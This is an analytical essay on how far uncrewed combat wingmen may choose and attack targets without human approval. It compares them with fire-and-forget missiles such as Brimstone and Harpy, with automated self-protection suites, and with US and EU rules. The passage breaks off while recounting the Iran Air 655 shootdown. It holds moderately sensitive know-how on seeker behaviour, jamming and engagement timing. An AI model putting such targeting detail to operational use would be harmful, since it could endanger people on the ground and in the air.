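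The wingman should keep this record because the two pilots cannot reliably agree over the link on who is in charge. When the first pilot sends "you have it", only a reply can show that the message arrived. The second pilot then needs another reply to know that the first one arrived, and so on. Computer scientists call this the two generals' problem and have proved that no number of confirmations over an unreliable link removes the doubt. If the wingman keeps the record, a pilot may still be mistaken about who is in charge, but the aircraft will accept approvals from only one person.

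An uncrewed wingman should accept a cancellation even from someone who could not have approved the attack. If the second pilot orders an attack and a controller in the E-7A notices an airliner, the wingman should obey the controller's order to stop. This rule means that one mistaken controller can stop a valid attack. An enemy who could forge cancellations could also keep the wingman from firing, so these messages need authentication too.

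When one pilot hands a wingman over to another, the first pilot's approvals should lapse unless the second pilot confirms them. The second pilot may not have seen the evidence and may have narrower authority, particularly if the two pilots are from different countries. Confirming every target again takes time, so it will usually be better to finish or cancel an attack before the handover.

Control can also pass from one program to another. The Lieber Institute reports that Northrop Grumman's Talon IQ testbed switched between three companies' autonomy software during a three-hour flight in April 2026. If a wingman switched software while an approved attack was pending, the new software would have to take over the approval, its expiry time and the record of who holds authority. Cancelling the approval and requesting a new one would be safer.

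### Losing the lead fighter

When the lead fighter stops transmitting, the wingman cannot distinguish between a shootdown, jamming and deliberate silence by the pilot. Commanders can list successors before take-off, perhaps the second fighter and then the E-7A, but the wingman still needs a rule for when to move down the list.

One method, borrowed from computer networks, is a lease. The lead pilot's authority lasts for 30 seconds unless the fighter's computer renews it. When the lease runs out, the wingman accepts a claim from the next crew on the list. If the lease is short, the next crew can replace a lost leader quickly, but brief jamming can also remove a leader who is still alive. If it is long, the wingmen have to wait while the enemy approaches. Two groups of aircraft closing at 600 metres per second come 18 km closer in 30 seconds.

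If nobody on the list is in contact, the wingman must use one of the fallbacks in the table. The pilot's authority should not pass to its software. The case is harder if the pilot approved a target ten seconds before being shot down. The pilot acted under authority that commanders had delegated, so the approval can reasonably stand until it expires, although nobody can cancel it before a successor takes over.

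If no other aircraft can take over, shooting down one fighter could leave four wingmen unable to fire their eight missiles, which would give an enemy good reason to concentrate on that fighter. A second fighter or an E-7A that can take control reduces this incentive, though the E-7A is hard to hide.

Public accounts of the main programmes leave out most of the rules for lost links and handovers. Boeing does not explain who else could have cancelled the Australian shot, or what the MQ-28 would have done if the E-7A had dropped out. Jennings (2026) reports in *Airbus DS to fast track CUC-T for Eurofighter* that Airbus wants the Eurofighter to be a "command fighter" by 2029 and is adding a connectivity function to its targeting pod, but does not say who would take over if the Eurofighter were lost. Both American wingmen are due to take part in the Emerald Flag exercise in December 2026. According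 to DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026), the US Air Force will not discuss the test plans and will release only "limited details" afterwards.

Some secrecy is justified, because an enemy who knew that 30 seconds of jamming would send every wingman home would jam for that long. But air forces could reveal whether an approval remains valid after contact is lost, and whether two people can ever hold release authority at once, without helping an enemy much.

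## Missiles that choose among targets after launch

A wingman needs a rule for what to do if it loses its datalink, but many missiles are built without a datalink. The crew launches such a missile towards a place and turns away, and the missile finds a target there by itself. Armed forces call this "fire-and-forget" and have relied on it for decades. People who want to give wingmen more freedom can cite this precedent and argue that if a crew may leave the final choice of target to a missile, it may also leave that choice to the aircraft that carries the missile.

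The strength of the argument depends on how much of the choice of target is left to the missile. Brimstone, a British missile of about 50 kg for attacking vehicles and boats, is a useful test. The Royal Air Force has described in detail how it searches for targets, and later paid to put a person back in charge of choosing them.

### How Brimstone searches

Before launch, the missile needs a target position, three distances and an attack mode, as the squadron weapons leader Jim Mulholland wrote in *The Royal Air Force's New Precision Strike Weapon* (2006). The distances set where the missile starts searching, stops searching and destroys itself. It flies the first part of its flight on autopilot with its radar not yet searching, and works out its position by measuring its own movements. A crew can use the start distance to send the missile safely over friendly troops, according to Think Defence,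 a British website on military equipment.

The radar in the nose works at 94 GHz, a wavelength of about 3 mm, which lets a small antenna produce a narrow beam. Defense Media Network's *Dual-Mode Brimstone Missile Proves Itself in Combat* gives the beam's width as one degree, or about 17 metres at a distance of 1 km. The beam sweeps from side to side as the missile moves forward, building up an image of the ground. Software compares the objects in the image with a stored library of targets. According to Think Defence, the software can tell a tank from a truck, a building or a tree, reject objects that do not match, and choose where on the target to hit.

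CSIS, an American think tank, calls the search area a "kill box". The missile identifies each target in it, whereas the pilot has to do so in the kill boxes that commanders set up for ground attacks.

The crew can launch several missiles at once without assigning a vehicle to each. Mulholland explains that in a column attack, each missile aims for a different place in the line of vehicles, depending on the order of release. In an area attack, 3 to 12 missiles calculate different search areas. Mulholland listed a datalink only as a future improvement, so in 2006 nobody could redirect a missile in this mode after launch.

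If Brimstone flies at 450 metres per second and starts searching 9 km from the launch point, a car travelling at 20 metres per second will have moved 400 metres in the 20 seconds before the search begins. The distance limits control where the missile searches, but vehicles the crew didn't know about may have entered that area by then.

### Why British forces wanted a laser

Brimstone originated in a British requirement endorsed in 1981, when NATO expected to face massed Soviet armour. The government stopped funding the project in 1990, revived it after the Gulf War and chose Brimstone in 1996. According to Think Defence, it won because it best protected the aircrew, who could fire from a distance and leave. Mulholland, Think Defence and Times Aerospace's *Brimstone proves a sure-fire success* all date the missile's entry into service to March 2005.

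Reports of the trial results are less consistent. Mulholland reports 21 hits from 22 missiles in the air force's evaluation, while Think Defence gives 30 from 31. Mulholland's figure is probably more reliable because it comes from inside the service, although the two may count different sets of shots. Both hit rates are above 95%, but they measure how reliably the missile hits a tank on a test range, not how reliably it avoids a bus on a road.

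Britain's next wars were in Iraq and Afghanistan, where there were few tanks and many civilians. FlightGlobal (2008) reported that the fire-and-forget mode had troubled planners since the missile entered service. The air force wanted a "man-in-the-loop" function to reduce targeting errors and harm to civilians. Defense Media Network adds that the rules of engagement required a person to watch the attack until impact, because a school bus full of children and a pickup full of insurgents look much the same on radar. The example is exaggerated, since the radar measures shape and a bus is far longer than a pickup. But the rule makes sense for two identical pickups, because radar can't show who is inside.

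The solution was a second seeker that detects laser light, which gave people back the choice of target. The aircraft's crew, another aircraft or a soldier on the ground points a laser at the target, and the missile homes in on the reflection. If the target is a fast vehicle, the laser can single it out while the radar helps to track it. Britain awarded the contract in August 2007, and a Tornado crew flew the first operational sortie with the new version over Iraq on 18 December 2008. A parliamentary answer quoted by Think Defence put the development cost at about £10 million, less than 3% of the £370 million it cost to develop the original missile.

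Britain kept the original mode as an option on the upgraded missile. FlightGlobal reported that most British Brimstones still had only the radar seeker after the first upgrades.

### The salvo in Libya

British crews first used the radar-guided salvo in combat on 15 September 2011, more than six years after the missile entered service. Tornados from Gioia del Colle in Italy flew to Sebha in southern Libya after reports that Muammar Gaddafi's troops were shelling civilians there. NATO had found a large concentration of armoured vehicles. The British government's *RAF conducts precision strikes over Libya* (2011) states that the crews fired "some two-dozen missiles", each guided to a separate target. Observers saw seven or eight vehicles on fire, and the government thought the attack had probably destroyed or badly damaged others.

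According to a more exact account quoted by Think Defence, two Tornados fired 22 missiles, 12 of them in one salvo from a single aircraft. The two accounts are compatible, but neither includes what most of the missiles hit. Defense Media Network reports a 98% success rate for more than 120 Brimstones fired in Libya. Most of those shots were probably laser-guided, so the figure is weak evidence about the salvo.

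People made the most important decisions at Sebha. They found the vehicles, judged them to be military and set the area the missiles would search. The missiles then selected which vehicle each would hit. People did delegate a real decision, but a much narrower one than if they had launched the missiles without knowing whether there were any tanks near Sebha.

The current version, Brimstone 3, keeps both methods. MBDA's data sheet *Brimstone* (2018) advertised a person in the loop as a way to meet "restrictive rules of engagement", and MBDA's *Brimstone* (2023) still lists a fire-and-forget mode for use against several targets at once. *Next steps for BRIMSTONE 3, SPEAR 3 and SEA VENOM* (Molinelli, 2025) reports that a £197 million software order gives the new version all the modes developed over the years.

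*Brimstone 3 cleared for use on Protector drone* (Allison, 2026) reports that a British minister confirmed in October 2026 that the missile was cleared for operational use on Protector, an uncrewed aircraft flown by crews on the ground. *MBDA retrasa al año 2027 la integración del nuevo misil Brimstone 3* (Libertad Digital, 2026) reports that its introduction on the Typhoon, the British Eurofighter, has slipped to 2027. An uncrewed British aircraft can therefore already carry a missile designed to pick its own target, though neither report specifies which modes the clearance covers. Spain and Germany also plan to put Brimstone on their Eurofighters, so a German pilot may one day command wingmen from a fighter that carries it.

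### Missiles against aircraft and ships

Long-range air-to-air missiles usually rely less on the seeker. Examples are the American AMRAAM, which both US wingmen have fired, and Meteor, which *What Europe Needs Next In Beyond-Visual-Range Air-To-Air Missiles* (Newdick, 2026) treats as the European benchmark. For most of its flight, such a missile steers by updates about one particular aircraft. The small radar in its nose has a short range, so it takes over late. If the radar switches on 15 km from the target and the two are closing at 1,500 metres per second, the missile has ten seconds to find and hit it.

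The seeker searches around the target's predicted position for an echo that fits. It is looking for the aircraft that the pilot chose, whereas Brimstone's radar mode looks for a type of object. But the seeker generally cannot identify whose aircraft it has found, so if a friendly fighter is close to the target when the radar switches on, the missile may follow the wrong one. The risk grows if the updates stop early, because the target may be kilometres from its last reported position. Pilots can reduce the risk by sending updates until the seeker takes over, but this keeps them closer to the enemy for longer.

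Anti-ship missiles have to search for their targets because ships move while the missiles are in flight. A missile flying at 280 metres per second takes about six minutes to cover 100 km, and a ship moving at 30 knots travels more than 5 km in that time. Missiles with older radar seekers mostly attacked the first large echo they found. Some newer missiles, such as Norway's Naval Strike Missile, compare an infrared image with stored features of ship types, so they can look for a particular class of warship and ignore others.

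An accident off Hawaii in December 1988 shows the danger of the older method. During an exercise, a US Navy F/A-18 fired an unarmed Harpoon at an old hulk. The missile locked onto an Indian merchant ship, the Jag Vivek, and killed a crewman, the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported. The navy said the ship was in restricted waters. Its captain replied that he had followed a course given by the navy, which had told him 40 minutes before the impact that he was out of danger, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Freighter in Restricted Waters When Hit by Missile, Navy Says* (1988). Either way, the pilot had approved an attack only on the hulk, but the missile could be relied on to follow that choice only if no other ship was in its search area.

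Recognising target types reduces this danger but does not remove it. In one trial of the naval version of Brimstone, a single button press launched several missiles, which destroyed three small boats inside a set area and left neutral boats nearby undamaged. It is unclear from MBDA's description, quoted by Think Defence, whether the neutral boats were inside the area. If they were outside, the boundary may have protected them, and the trial does not show that the seeker could tell an attacker's speedboat from a fisherman's.

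### How far the precedent reaches

American policy supports the argument from precedent. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), the Pentagon defines semi-autonomous weapons as those meant to engage only targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected, and its examples include fire-and-forget missiles and missiles that lock on after launch. The United States therefore accepts that a machine may make the final choice within a group that a person has selected.

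Whether a missile counts as semi-autonomous depends on what the operator has selected as well as on what the missile can do. Brimstone fits the definition when a crew fires it at a column that people have found, but fits poorly when a crew fires it into a valley because tanks might be there. Semi-autonomous weapons are not exempt from scrutiny. The US Department of Defense applies its directive to guided munitions capable of automated target selection, and according to War on the Rocks, semi-autonomous weapons have to pass the same basic evaluation as autonomous ones.

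Within these limits, the precedent supports giving wingmen some freedom. Suppose a pilot finds eight tanks in open desert and orders a wingman to attack them. If the wingman's software assigns a missile to each tank, it decides no more than the missiles did at Sebha. It may even do better than those missiles, because it can view the targets from several angles before firing and hold fire if a bus drives up.

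The comparison becomes much weaker when the wingman has to find the group itself. In the earlier model of aircraft entering a box, the expected number of newcomers is proportional to both the area and the time. Suppose a Brimstone searches a strip of ground 1 km wide and 4.5 km long, and hits a target 30 seconds after launch. A wingman with permission to attack in a box 50 km on each side for two hours covers about 560 times the area for 240 times as long. If traffic were equally dense in both areas, the wingman would encounter roughly 130,000 times as many newcomers. Comparing it with a salvo of 12 missiles with separate search areas would reduce that factor only to about 11,000. Real traffic varies too much for these figures to be estimates of risk, but differences this large make a good safety record for the missile little evidence about the wingman.

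Some weapons already in use fall between the two. The Royal Air Force's ALARM, which it retired in 2013, could hang from a parachute and wait for an enemy radar to switch on. Israel's Harpy can circle over a large area until it detects a radar signal, then dive into the source.

| Weapon | What people choose beforehand | How long it searches | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range air-to-air missile | One aircraft | Seconds | One |
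| Brimstone, as used at Sebha | A group of vehicles | Seconds | One per missile |
| ALARM, waiting under its parachute | An area and a kind of radar | Minutes | One |
| Harpy | An area, a time limit and a kind of radar | Up to the time limit | One |
| Wingman told to attack any fighter in an area | An area, a time limit and a type of aircraft | An hour or more | Several |

Harpy is therefore a closer precedent than Brimstone for a wingman with a broad order, but it is far more controversial. Enemark's evidence to a House of Lords committee, *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, uses Harpy to show that a weapon can have firm limits in time and space and still lack meaningful human control. Harpy attacks only radars, but it apparently does not abort the attack if people unexpectedly come close to one. This weakness lasts for Harpy's whole flight, compared with a few seconds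 in Brimstone's radar mode.

### The differences that matter

Enemark lists five signs of meaningful human control: people control the selection and engagement of targets, they can intervene in time, they do not trust the AI too much, they can fairly be blamed, and the design itself secures their control. Brimstone's radar mode does badly on intervention, since nobody can stop the missile after launch. But requiring the chance to intervene until impact would also rule out shells and unguided bombs, which nobody proposes. A person can exercise control before launch if they know enough about the target area and that knowledge stays accurate until the weapon arrives.

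Whether an attack is morally acceptable therefore depends mostly on what the person approving it knows. Search time and area matter because they determine how quickly that knowledge goes out of date. A thirty-second search can be too long beside a busy road, while an hour may be acceptable over sea that a radar aircraft is watching, if its crew can still cancel the attack.

A wingman that revises its plan can undermine this knowledge even before a time limit runs out. A Brimstone crew knows where the missile will search because they set the distances. A wingman that finds one valley empty may move on to a second that no person has checked. A fixed outer boundary helps only if someone has examined everything inside it.

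A wingman that mistakes a bus for an armoured vehicle can repeat the error with every missile it carries, whereas a single missile can make it only once. Salvoes share part of this problem, because all 12 missiles from one Tornado presumably used the same library. But unlike a salvo, a wingman can pause after its first shot and send back a picture.

An attacker must verify the target, and must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. What these legal duties require depends largely on what is feasible. A crew can do almost nothing in a missile's last ten seconds, so it has to take its precautions before launch. In an hour, the people responsible for a wingman can look at new pictures, ask a controller or order the aircraft to wait. The reason for letting a missile strike without further approval therefore does not apply to an aircraft that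 can request it. If jamming blocks the request, the aircraft can usually still keep its missiles and fly home.

Other differences matter less. Whether the machine comes back affects the budget but not the people on the ground. Whether the software chooses a target before or after the weapon leaves the aircraft also makes little difference, except that a choice made before release is easier to stop.

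Air forces could also combine the two kinds of selection. A wingman might find a group of vehicles, classify them as hostile and fire a salvo of Brimstones in radar mode. Each missile would then choose a vehicle within the group, as the missiles did at Sebha. But at Sebha people had found the vehicles and judged them to be military. If the wingman's software did that instead, under an order to attack any armour in the area, no person would have selected either the group or the individual vehicles.

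## Self-defence when there is no time to ask

Fighter crews already let software respond to an attack without asking them first, because a missile can arrive within seconds of the first warning, while the pilot is turning hard to avoid it. Supporters of more freedom for uncrewed wingmen can cite this as a second precedent, alongside fire-and-forget missiles. But today's systems protect a fighter mainly by deceiving the missile, whereas an armed wingman could also destroy the aircraft or ground site that fired the missile.

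### How Praetorian and SPECTRA respond

The Eurofighter, which Britain calls the Typhoon, carries a self-protection suite named Praetorian. Receivers in the wingtips identify radars by their signals. According to *Praetorian Today*, by EuroDASS, the consortium that makes the suite, the cockpit display can then show the area each weapon can reach, so that the pilot can fly around it. The aircraft's manufacturer, Eurofighter, says the warning can come as soon as a missile system starts to look at the aircraft.

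Heat-seeking missiles carry no radar for these receivers to detect, so the Typhoon also has a missile warner, a small radar with two antennas facing forward and one facing back. It can track a missile even after the motor has burned out, and it can release chaff and flares by itself. SPECTRA, the equivalent suite on the French Rafale, detects approaching missiles by their heat. Its warner does not reveal the aircraft by transmitting, but it cannot measure distance directly, so the time to impact is harder to estimate.

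A central computer then ranks the threats and coordinates the countermeasures. *Keeping Praetorian on Guard* (Scott, 2023) describes this process on the Typhoon as fully automated, down to authorizing particular jamming techniques. Chaff, a cloud of thin reflective strips, gives radar a false target, and flares do the same for heat-seeking missiles. The jammer records incoming radar pulses and sends back altered copies, so the radar measures the wrong distance or speed. Because some missiles home in on jamming, the Typhoon can also trail a transmitter on a 100-metre cable to draw them away. *Enhancing the Typhoon's Praetorian guard* (Leonardo, 2026) also lists BriteCloud, an expendable decoy with its own transmitter.

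People make most decisions about these responses before take-off. Each air force writes its own mission data for Praetorian, so a British and a German Eurofighter could respond differently to the same signal. In flight, countermeasure dispensers on Western fighters commonly offer a manual mode, a semi-automatic mode that waits for the pilot's consent, and an automatic mode. A pilot who selects automatic mode approves the response in advance, much as a commander does with pre-delegated approval, but the response is a burst of flares rather than an attack.

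The software may also eventually decide which threats the pilot hears about. Phil Liddiard, a vice president at Leonardo, told Scott that knowing a radar's mode helps to decide whether to alert the pilot. Withholding an alert spares a busy pilot distraction, but the pilot cannot correct a decision they never see. EuroDASS was also exploring machine learning to recognise and jam previously unrecorded signals. Such software changes too quickly to repeat the full safety clearance each time, so Liddiard suggested using it to give the pilot additional advice.

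### Ten seconds or three

Ignoring the aircraft's own motion, a missile flying at 1 km/s arrives ten seconds after a warner detects it at 10 km, or three seconds after detection at 3 km. With detection at 10 km, the pilot has 7.7 seconds if the aircraft is flying towards the missile at 300 m/s, and 14.3 seconds if it is flying away at that speed. Scott reports that the Typhoon's forward-facing antennas have more sensitive amplifiers because closing speeds from ahead are so high.

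Only part of this time is available for a decision. Suppose the sensor needs half a second to confirm that the object is a missile, and a countermeasure needs two seconds to take effect. A pilot needs three seconds to understand the warning and answer it. If the missile is heading for a wingman and the pilot is in another aircraft, sending the question and answer over the datalink takes another second.

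| Time left after | Detected at 10 km | Detected at 3 km |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 10 s | 3 s |
| Confirming the missile (0.5 s) | 9.5 s | 2.5 s |
| Allowing for the countermeasure to work (2 s) | 7.5 s | 0.5 s |
| A pilot's decision (3 s) | 4.5 s | 2.5 s too late |
| Sending the question and answer (1 s) | 3.5 s | 3.5 s too late |

The delays add up to 2.5 seconds for an automatic response and 6.5 seconds if a pilot in another aircraft has to approve it. At 1 km/s, the warner must therefore detect the missile at least 2.5 km away for an automatic response to work, or 6.5 km away if that pilot is asked. If it detects the missile between those distances, waiting for the pilot's answer means losing the aircraft. A pilot in the threatened aircraft doesn't need the link, but the warner must still detect the missile at least 5.5 km away. The delays are illustrative, and three seconds is an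 optimistic decision time for a pilot who is also directing three other wingmen.

Better sensors can reduce the need for the automatic response by detecting missiles earlier, which leaves more time to ask the pilot. If another aircraft detects the launch from 60 km away and reports it through the combat cloud, the pilot has about a minute. A group of wingmen flying ahead should detect many launches earlier than the fighter would.

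### From decoys to return fire

A threatened aircraft can respond in four main ways.

| Response | What it acts on | Uses destructive force | Likely to kill people | Can stop the missile already in flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chaff, flares and decoys | The missile's seeker | No | No | Yes |
| Jamming | The seeker or the radar guiding the missile | No | No | Yes |
| Shooting down the missile | The missile | Yes | No | Yes |
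| Firing at the launcher | An aircraft or ground site | Yes | Yes | Rarely |

Even a decoy can contribute to deaths, because the missile it diverts may hit something else. In May 1982, during the Falklands War, chaff from British warships apparently diverted Argentine Exocet missiles, which then hit the container ship Atlantic Conveyor. Twelve people died. Commanders accept this risk because the alternative is to let the missile hit its intended target. The risk does not justify making the pilot approve each flare.

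Automatic guns on warships and launchers on some tanks already shoot at incoming missiles. The US Air Force has funded research into a miniature missile that could do the same for aircraft. Suppose such an interceptor averages 700 metres per second and launches one second after the aircraft's warning system detects a missile 10 km away. The two meet about 3.7 km from the aircraft. If a pilot takes three more seconds to approve the launch, they meet at about 2.5 km, which leaves less time for a second attempt. If the missile is detected at 3 km, an automatic launch stops it about 800 metres away, but if the pilot takes three more seconds to approve, the missile hits before the interceptor launches.

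Shooting down a missile is unlikely to kill anyone, but software can mistake a crewed aircraft for a missile, as Patriot's did with a Tornado in 2003. In February 1991, an automatic gun on an American frigate fired at chaff from the battleship USS Missouri, and several rounds struck the battleship. An interceptor on a wingman should therefore have a short range and attack only small objects that are closing faster than any nearby aircraft could. It also needs a signal when friendly aircraft are firing missiles.

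Firing at the launcher, by contrast, seldom saves the aircraft. If a battery 40 km away has fired and the warning sensor detects its missile at 10 km, the missile arrives in ten seconds. A missile that the wingman fires back at 1 km/s needs 40 seconds to reach the battery, which is 30 seconds too late. Some missiles depend on the launcher's radar for guidance, so destroying it in time would help, but jamming can disrupt the guidance much sooner.

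The main benefit of return fire is that it can prevent the next launch, since a battery may have several missiles ready. But this makes it an ordinary decision about whether to attack a target, and waiting a few seconds to ask a person rarely affects whether the aircraft survives. The wingman can keep using decoys and jamming while the pilot looks at the evidence.

That evidence can also be poor. A warning system shows where a missile is coming from, but not always who fired it. Batteries may be close to homes. In 2003, a US F-16 hit a friendly Patriot battery even though a pilot was there to judge the threat.

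### Whether a wingman may kill to save itself

Most armed forces recognise a right of unit self-defence. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement*, which military lawyers wrote for the International Institute of Humanitarian Law in 2009, describes it as a commander's right to defend the unit, and other units of the same nation, against an actual or imminent attack. Some states also treat it as a duty. The US standing rules of engagement do, and they allow commanders to respond both to a hostile act and to "hostile intent", meaning the threat of imminent force.

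The right to self-defence belongs to the commander, so an uncrewed wingman has none of its own. A commander may still defend it as part of the unit, but only with force that is necessary and proportionate. National rules differ on whether soldiers may kill to protect property alone. Killing a foreign pilot in peacetime to save an uncrewed aircraft that costs about €20 million would be hard to justify, especially if the wingman could turn away.

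In an armed conflict, enemy fighters and missile batteries are normally lawful targets whether or not they have fired. Calling a shot self-defence therefore matters more for who may approve it than for whether it is lawful, because crews may fire in self-defence even under "weapons hold", the most restrictive order available. If an air force extended this exception to a wingman's software, the software could attack people under that order too. If the software also counted a radar lock as hostile intent, it could attack even when the enemy had launched nothing.

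Supporters of a broader right can argue that losing wingmen also endangers the fighter. If an enemy can destroy four wingmen without risk, the pilot behind them may be next. This is a good reason to let wingmen shoot back, but a much weaker reason to let them do it without approval. The pilot they are protecting can usually approve the attack, and often has more time to do so than a wingman's warning suggests.

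The case for automatic return fire is strongest when jamming has cut the link and a battery keeps firing at the crewed fighter. A commander could prepare for this by approving attacks on batteries of a certain type, inside a marked area, that have already launched at the fighter. This pre-delegated approval needs the same limits on time, place and number of weapons as any other, because the software is no better at identifying a battery when the attack is called self-defence.

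An uncrewed wingman can also protect the pilot without killing anyone. It can fly between the missile and the fighter and switch on a transmitter to draw the missile to itself. No commander could reasonably order a human wingman to do this, but it is one of the best uses for an aircraft that an air force is willing to lose. Because these defences don't kill anyone, the wingman's software should be allowed to use decoys and jamming whenever it detects an attack, and to launch interceptors at missiles that threaten either aircraft. A person should approve any shot at the launcher, even when the missile was heading for the fighter.

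### False alarms in peacetime

Automatic defences are used mostly in peacetime, when almost every missile warning is false. Liddiard told Scott that combining radar and infrared in the Typhoon's missile warner should "significantly reduce false alarms", which suggests that false alarms are a problem with the existing one.

Suppose a warner gives one false alarm every 100 flight hours. In a war with one real missile every 100 hours, half of its warnings are right. Over 10,000 hours of peacetime flying with no real missiles, the same warner gives about 100 warnings, all of them wrong. Responding with flares would only waste flares, but firing at the supposed launcher each time would start about 100 attacks on aircraft or ground sites that have done nothing. A second check that catches 99% of these errors would still leave an average of one attack over those 10,000 hours.

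Peacetime interceptions also produce warnings that are correct but misleading. Fighters that meet near a border often fly close together with their radars on, and one pilot may lock radar onto the other aircraft only to intimidate its crew. That aircraft's self-protection suite can identify the radar and perhaps its mode, but the signal may be the same as when a pilot intends to shoot.

In September 2022 a Russian Su-27 released a missile near an unarmed British surveillance aircraft over the Black Sea. Russia blamed a technical malfunction, and the British defence secretary told Parliament that Britain's analysis supported this explanation. Press reports later said the Russian pilot had misunderstood an order and meant to hit the aircraft. Britain began sending fighters to escort these flights. If an armed wingman with automatic return fire had been there, it might have killed the Russian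 pilot, and the two governments could not have treated the launch as an accident. Even if the press reports are right and the software had correctly recognised an attack, returning fire could have started a battle between nuclear powers over one pilot's mistake.

Governments also respond differently to an attack on an aircraft with nobody on board. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Donald Trump cancelled a retaliatory strike, saying that an estimated 150 deaths would be disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. If the drone had automatically fired back at the Iranian battery, the United States would have retaliated before the president heard about the attack.

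Restraint may encourage harassment, because pilots may take more chances with an aircraft they know will never shoot. In March 2023 a Russian fighter hit the propeller of an American MQ-9 drone over the Black Sea, and the drone's operators had to bring it down in the water. But governments can answer harassment with escorts, protests or published video, and they can change those measures later if they misjudged what happened.

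### The American and European exceptions

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 exempts several defensive uses from the senior review that an autonomous weapon normally needs. The directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon, as War on the Rocks points out, so the exemptions waive a review rather than lift a ban. Exempt weapons still go through ordinary approval and testing, and officials must document why the exemption applies.

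Jamming falls under the widest exemption, which covers autonomous weapons that apply "non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel targets" and does not require an operator to supervise them.

For destructive force, the directive distinguishes between protecting people and protecting uncrewed vehicles. One exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that provide "local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks" on installations or platforms with people on them. For platforms, this includes "onboard and/or networked defense", whereas the 2012 version covered only onboard defence. The addition of "networked" appears to allow a wingman to shoot down a missile heading for the crewed fighter.

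The exemption for uncrewed vehicles is new. It covers operator-supervised weapons that "select and engage materiel targets for defending operationally deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles". Unlike the exemption for crewed platforms, it does not mention local defence or intercepting an attack. Read literally, it gives an air force more freedom to build weapons that defend an uncrewed wingman than ones that defend a crewed aircraft, though the drafters may have meant to allow only interception.

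"Materiel" means equipment, so the exemption does not cover weapons that select people as targets. But a crewed missile battery and a piloted fighter are both equipment, so an air force could argue that a wingman firing at either one is engaging a materiel target. Breaking Defense reported a warning from the drone researcher Zachary Kallenborn that the new wording makes it easier to develop armed robots that defend themselves. The exemption would be much safer if it covered only missiles and other uncrewed objects that are attacking the vehicle.

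Both destructive exemptions require operator supervision, which Just Security describes as the ability to intervene if something goes wrong. Nobody can realistically stop an interceptor in the second or two before it hits a missile, so supervision can only mean that a person can switch off a malfunctioning system before it fires again. A wingman that has lost its datalink has no supervisor. An automatic interceptor that keeps working after the link fails therefore fits the exemptions badly, although it may need to fire at that moment.

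The exemptions may change in the update the White House has ordered. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* dates the order to 5 June 2026, which put the deadline in early September. It also reports that the Pentagon must review the directive every year after that. The January 2023 wording appears to be the latest published version.

The European Union's rule instead governs what the European Defence Fund may pay for. Article 10(6) of the fund's regulation excludes the development of lethal autonomous weapons that can strike people without "the possibility for meaningful human control". It does not rule out funding for "early warning systems and countermeasures for defensive purposes". That wording dates from 2021 and is unchanged in the version consolidated to December 2025.

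Flares and jammers are plainly countermeasures, and an interceptor probably is too. None of them is a weapon for striking people, so the fund could probably support all three even without the exception. The exception matters most for defensive systems that might kill someone, where it is also least clear. The article does not specify whether a missile fired at the battery that attacked a wingman is a countermeasure. If it is, a company could seek money for an autonomous weapon against air defences by describing it as protection for aircraft. The European Commission screens proposals for serious ethical problems before it signs a funding agreement, and could ask then whether the system stops an incoming missile or attacks the people who launched it.

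## Whether air-to-air combat is an easier case than ground attack

Under the American directive, a piloted fighter over the open sea and a radar beside a hospital are both "materiel", but attacking the radar puts far more civilians at risk. People who want uncrewed wingmen to select their own targets can therefore start with air combat, where they can argue that few civilians fly through a battle, that fighters and bombers are military by nature, that sensors can tell them from civilian aircraft, that there is no time to ask a pilot, and that more and more targets have nobody on board. These arguments all hold for a cruise missile over an empty sea, but perhaps none of them holds for an unidentified aircraft climbing away from an open airport.

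### What an attacker must do

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, sets out the main duties. Under the rule of distinction, a force may attack only military objectives. Under Article 52, an object qualifies only if it contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. If there is doubt about an object that normally serves civilians, the attacker must presume that it is civilian.

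Article 51 prohibits attacks on civilians and indiscriminate attacks, such as those not directed at a specific military objective. Its proportionality rule also forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to verify the target as far as is feasible, choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm low, and refrain from disproportionate attacks. It also requires an attack to be called off if the target proves not to be military. The United States is not a party to the treaty but accepts similar duties as customary law.

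These duties usually require more knowledge of context when the target is on the ground. A fighter aircraft is military by nature, but many ground targets are military only because of their location, purpose or use, which can change within an hour. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), gives the examples of a hotel that temporarily houses troops and a bridge that troops are about to cross. Radar cannot show who is staying in a hotel. Anyone attacking a ground target must also consider indirect harm, such as a hospital losing its power supply.

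The treaty's detailed rules apply to air warfare that may affect civilians on land. For operations in the air, Article 57(4) requires "all reasonable precautions", which the ICRC's legal casebook describes as a little less demanding than "all feasible precautions". But a manual on air and missile warfare by the Harvard research programme HPCR (2014) calls for all feasible precautions to verify that an aircraft is a military objective. Besides the identification methods that fighters already use, it lists replies to radio warnings and information from air traffic control as ways to identify an aircraft. An uncrewed wingman can measure an aircraft's speed itself, but it must be given access to flight plans to check them.

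### Three airliners

The sky over a battle is usually empty of civilians because someone has closed the airspace. Ukraine closed its airspace when Russia invaded in February 2022, and airliners have not flown there since. In the three cases below, airliners were still flying. Crews on a ship or on the ground fired the missiles, so these were not air-to-air cases, but fighter pilots and wingmen could make many of the same mistakes.

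On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Gulf, fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that sailors had misread radar data and given the captain faulty information. The first official account described the aircraft as diving outside its air corridor at more than 500 mph. The investigation found that it was climbing inside the corridor at no more than 475 mph, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

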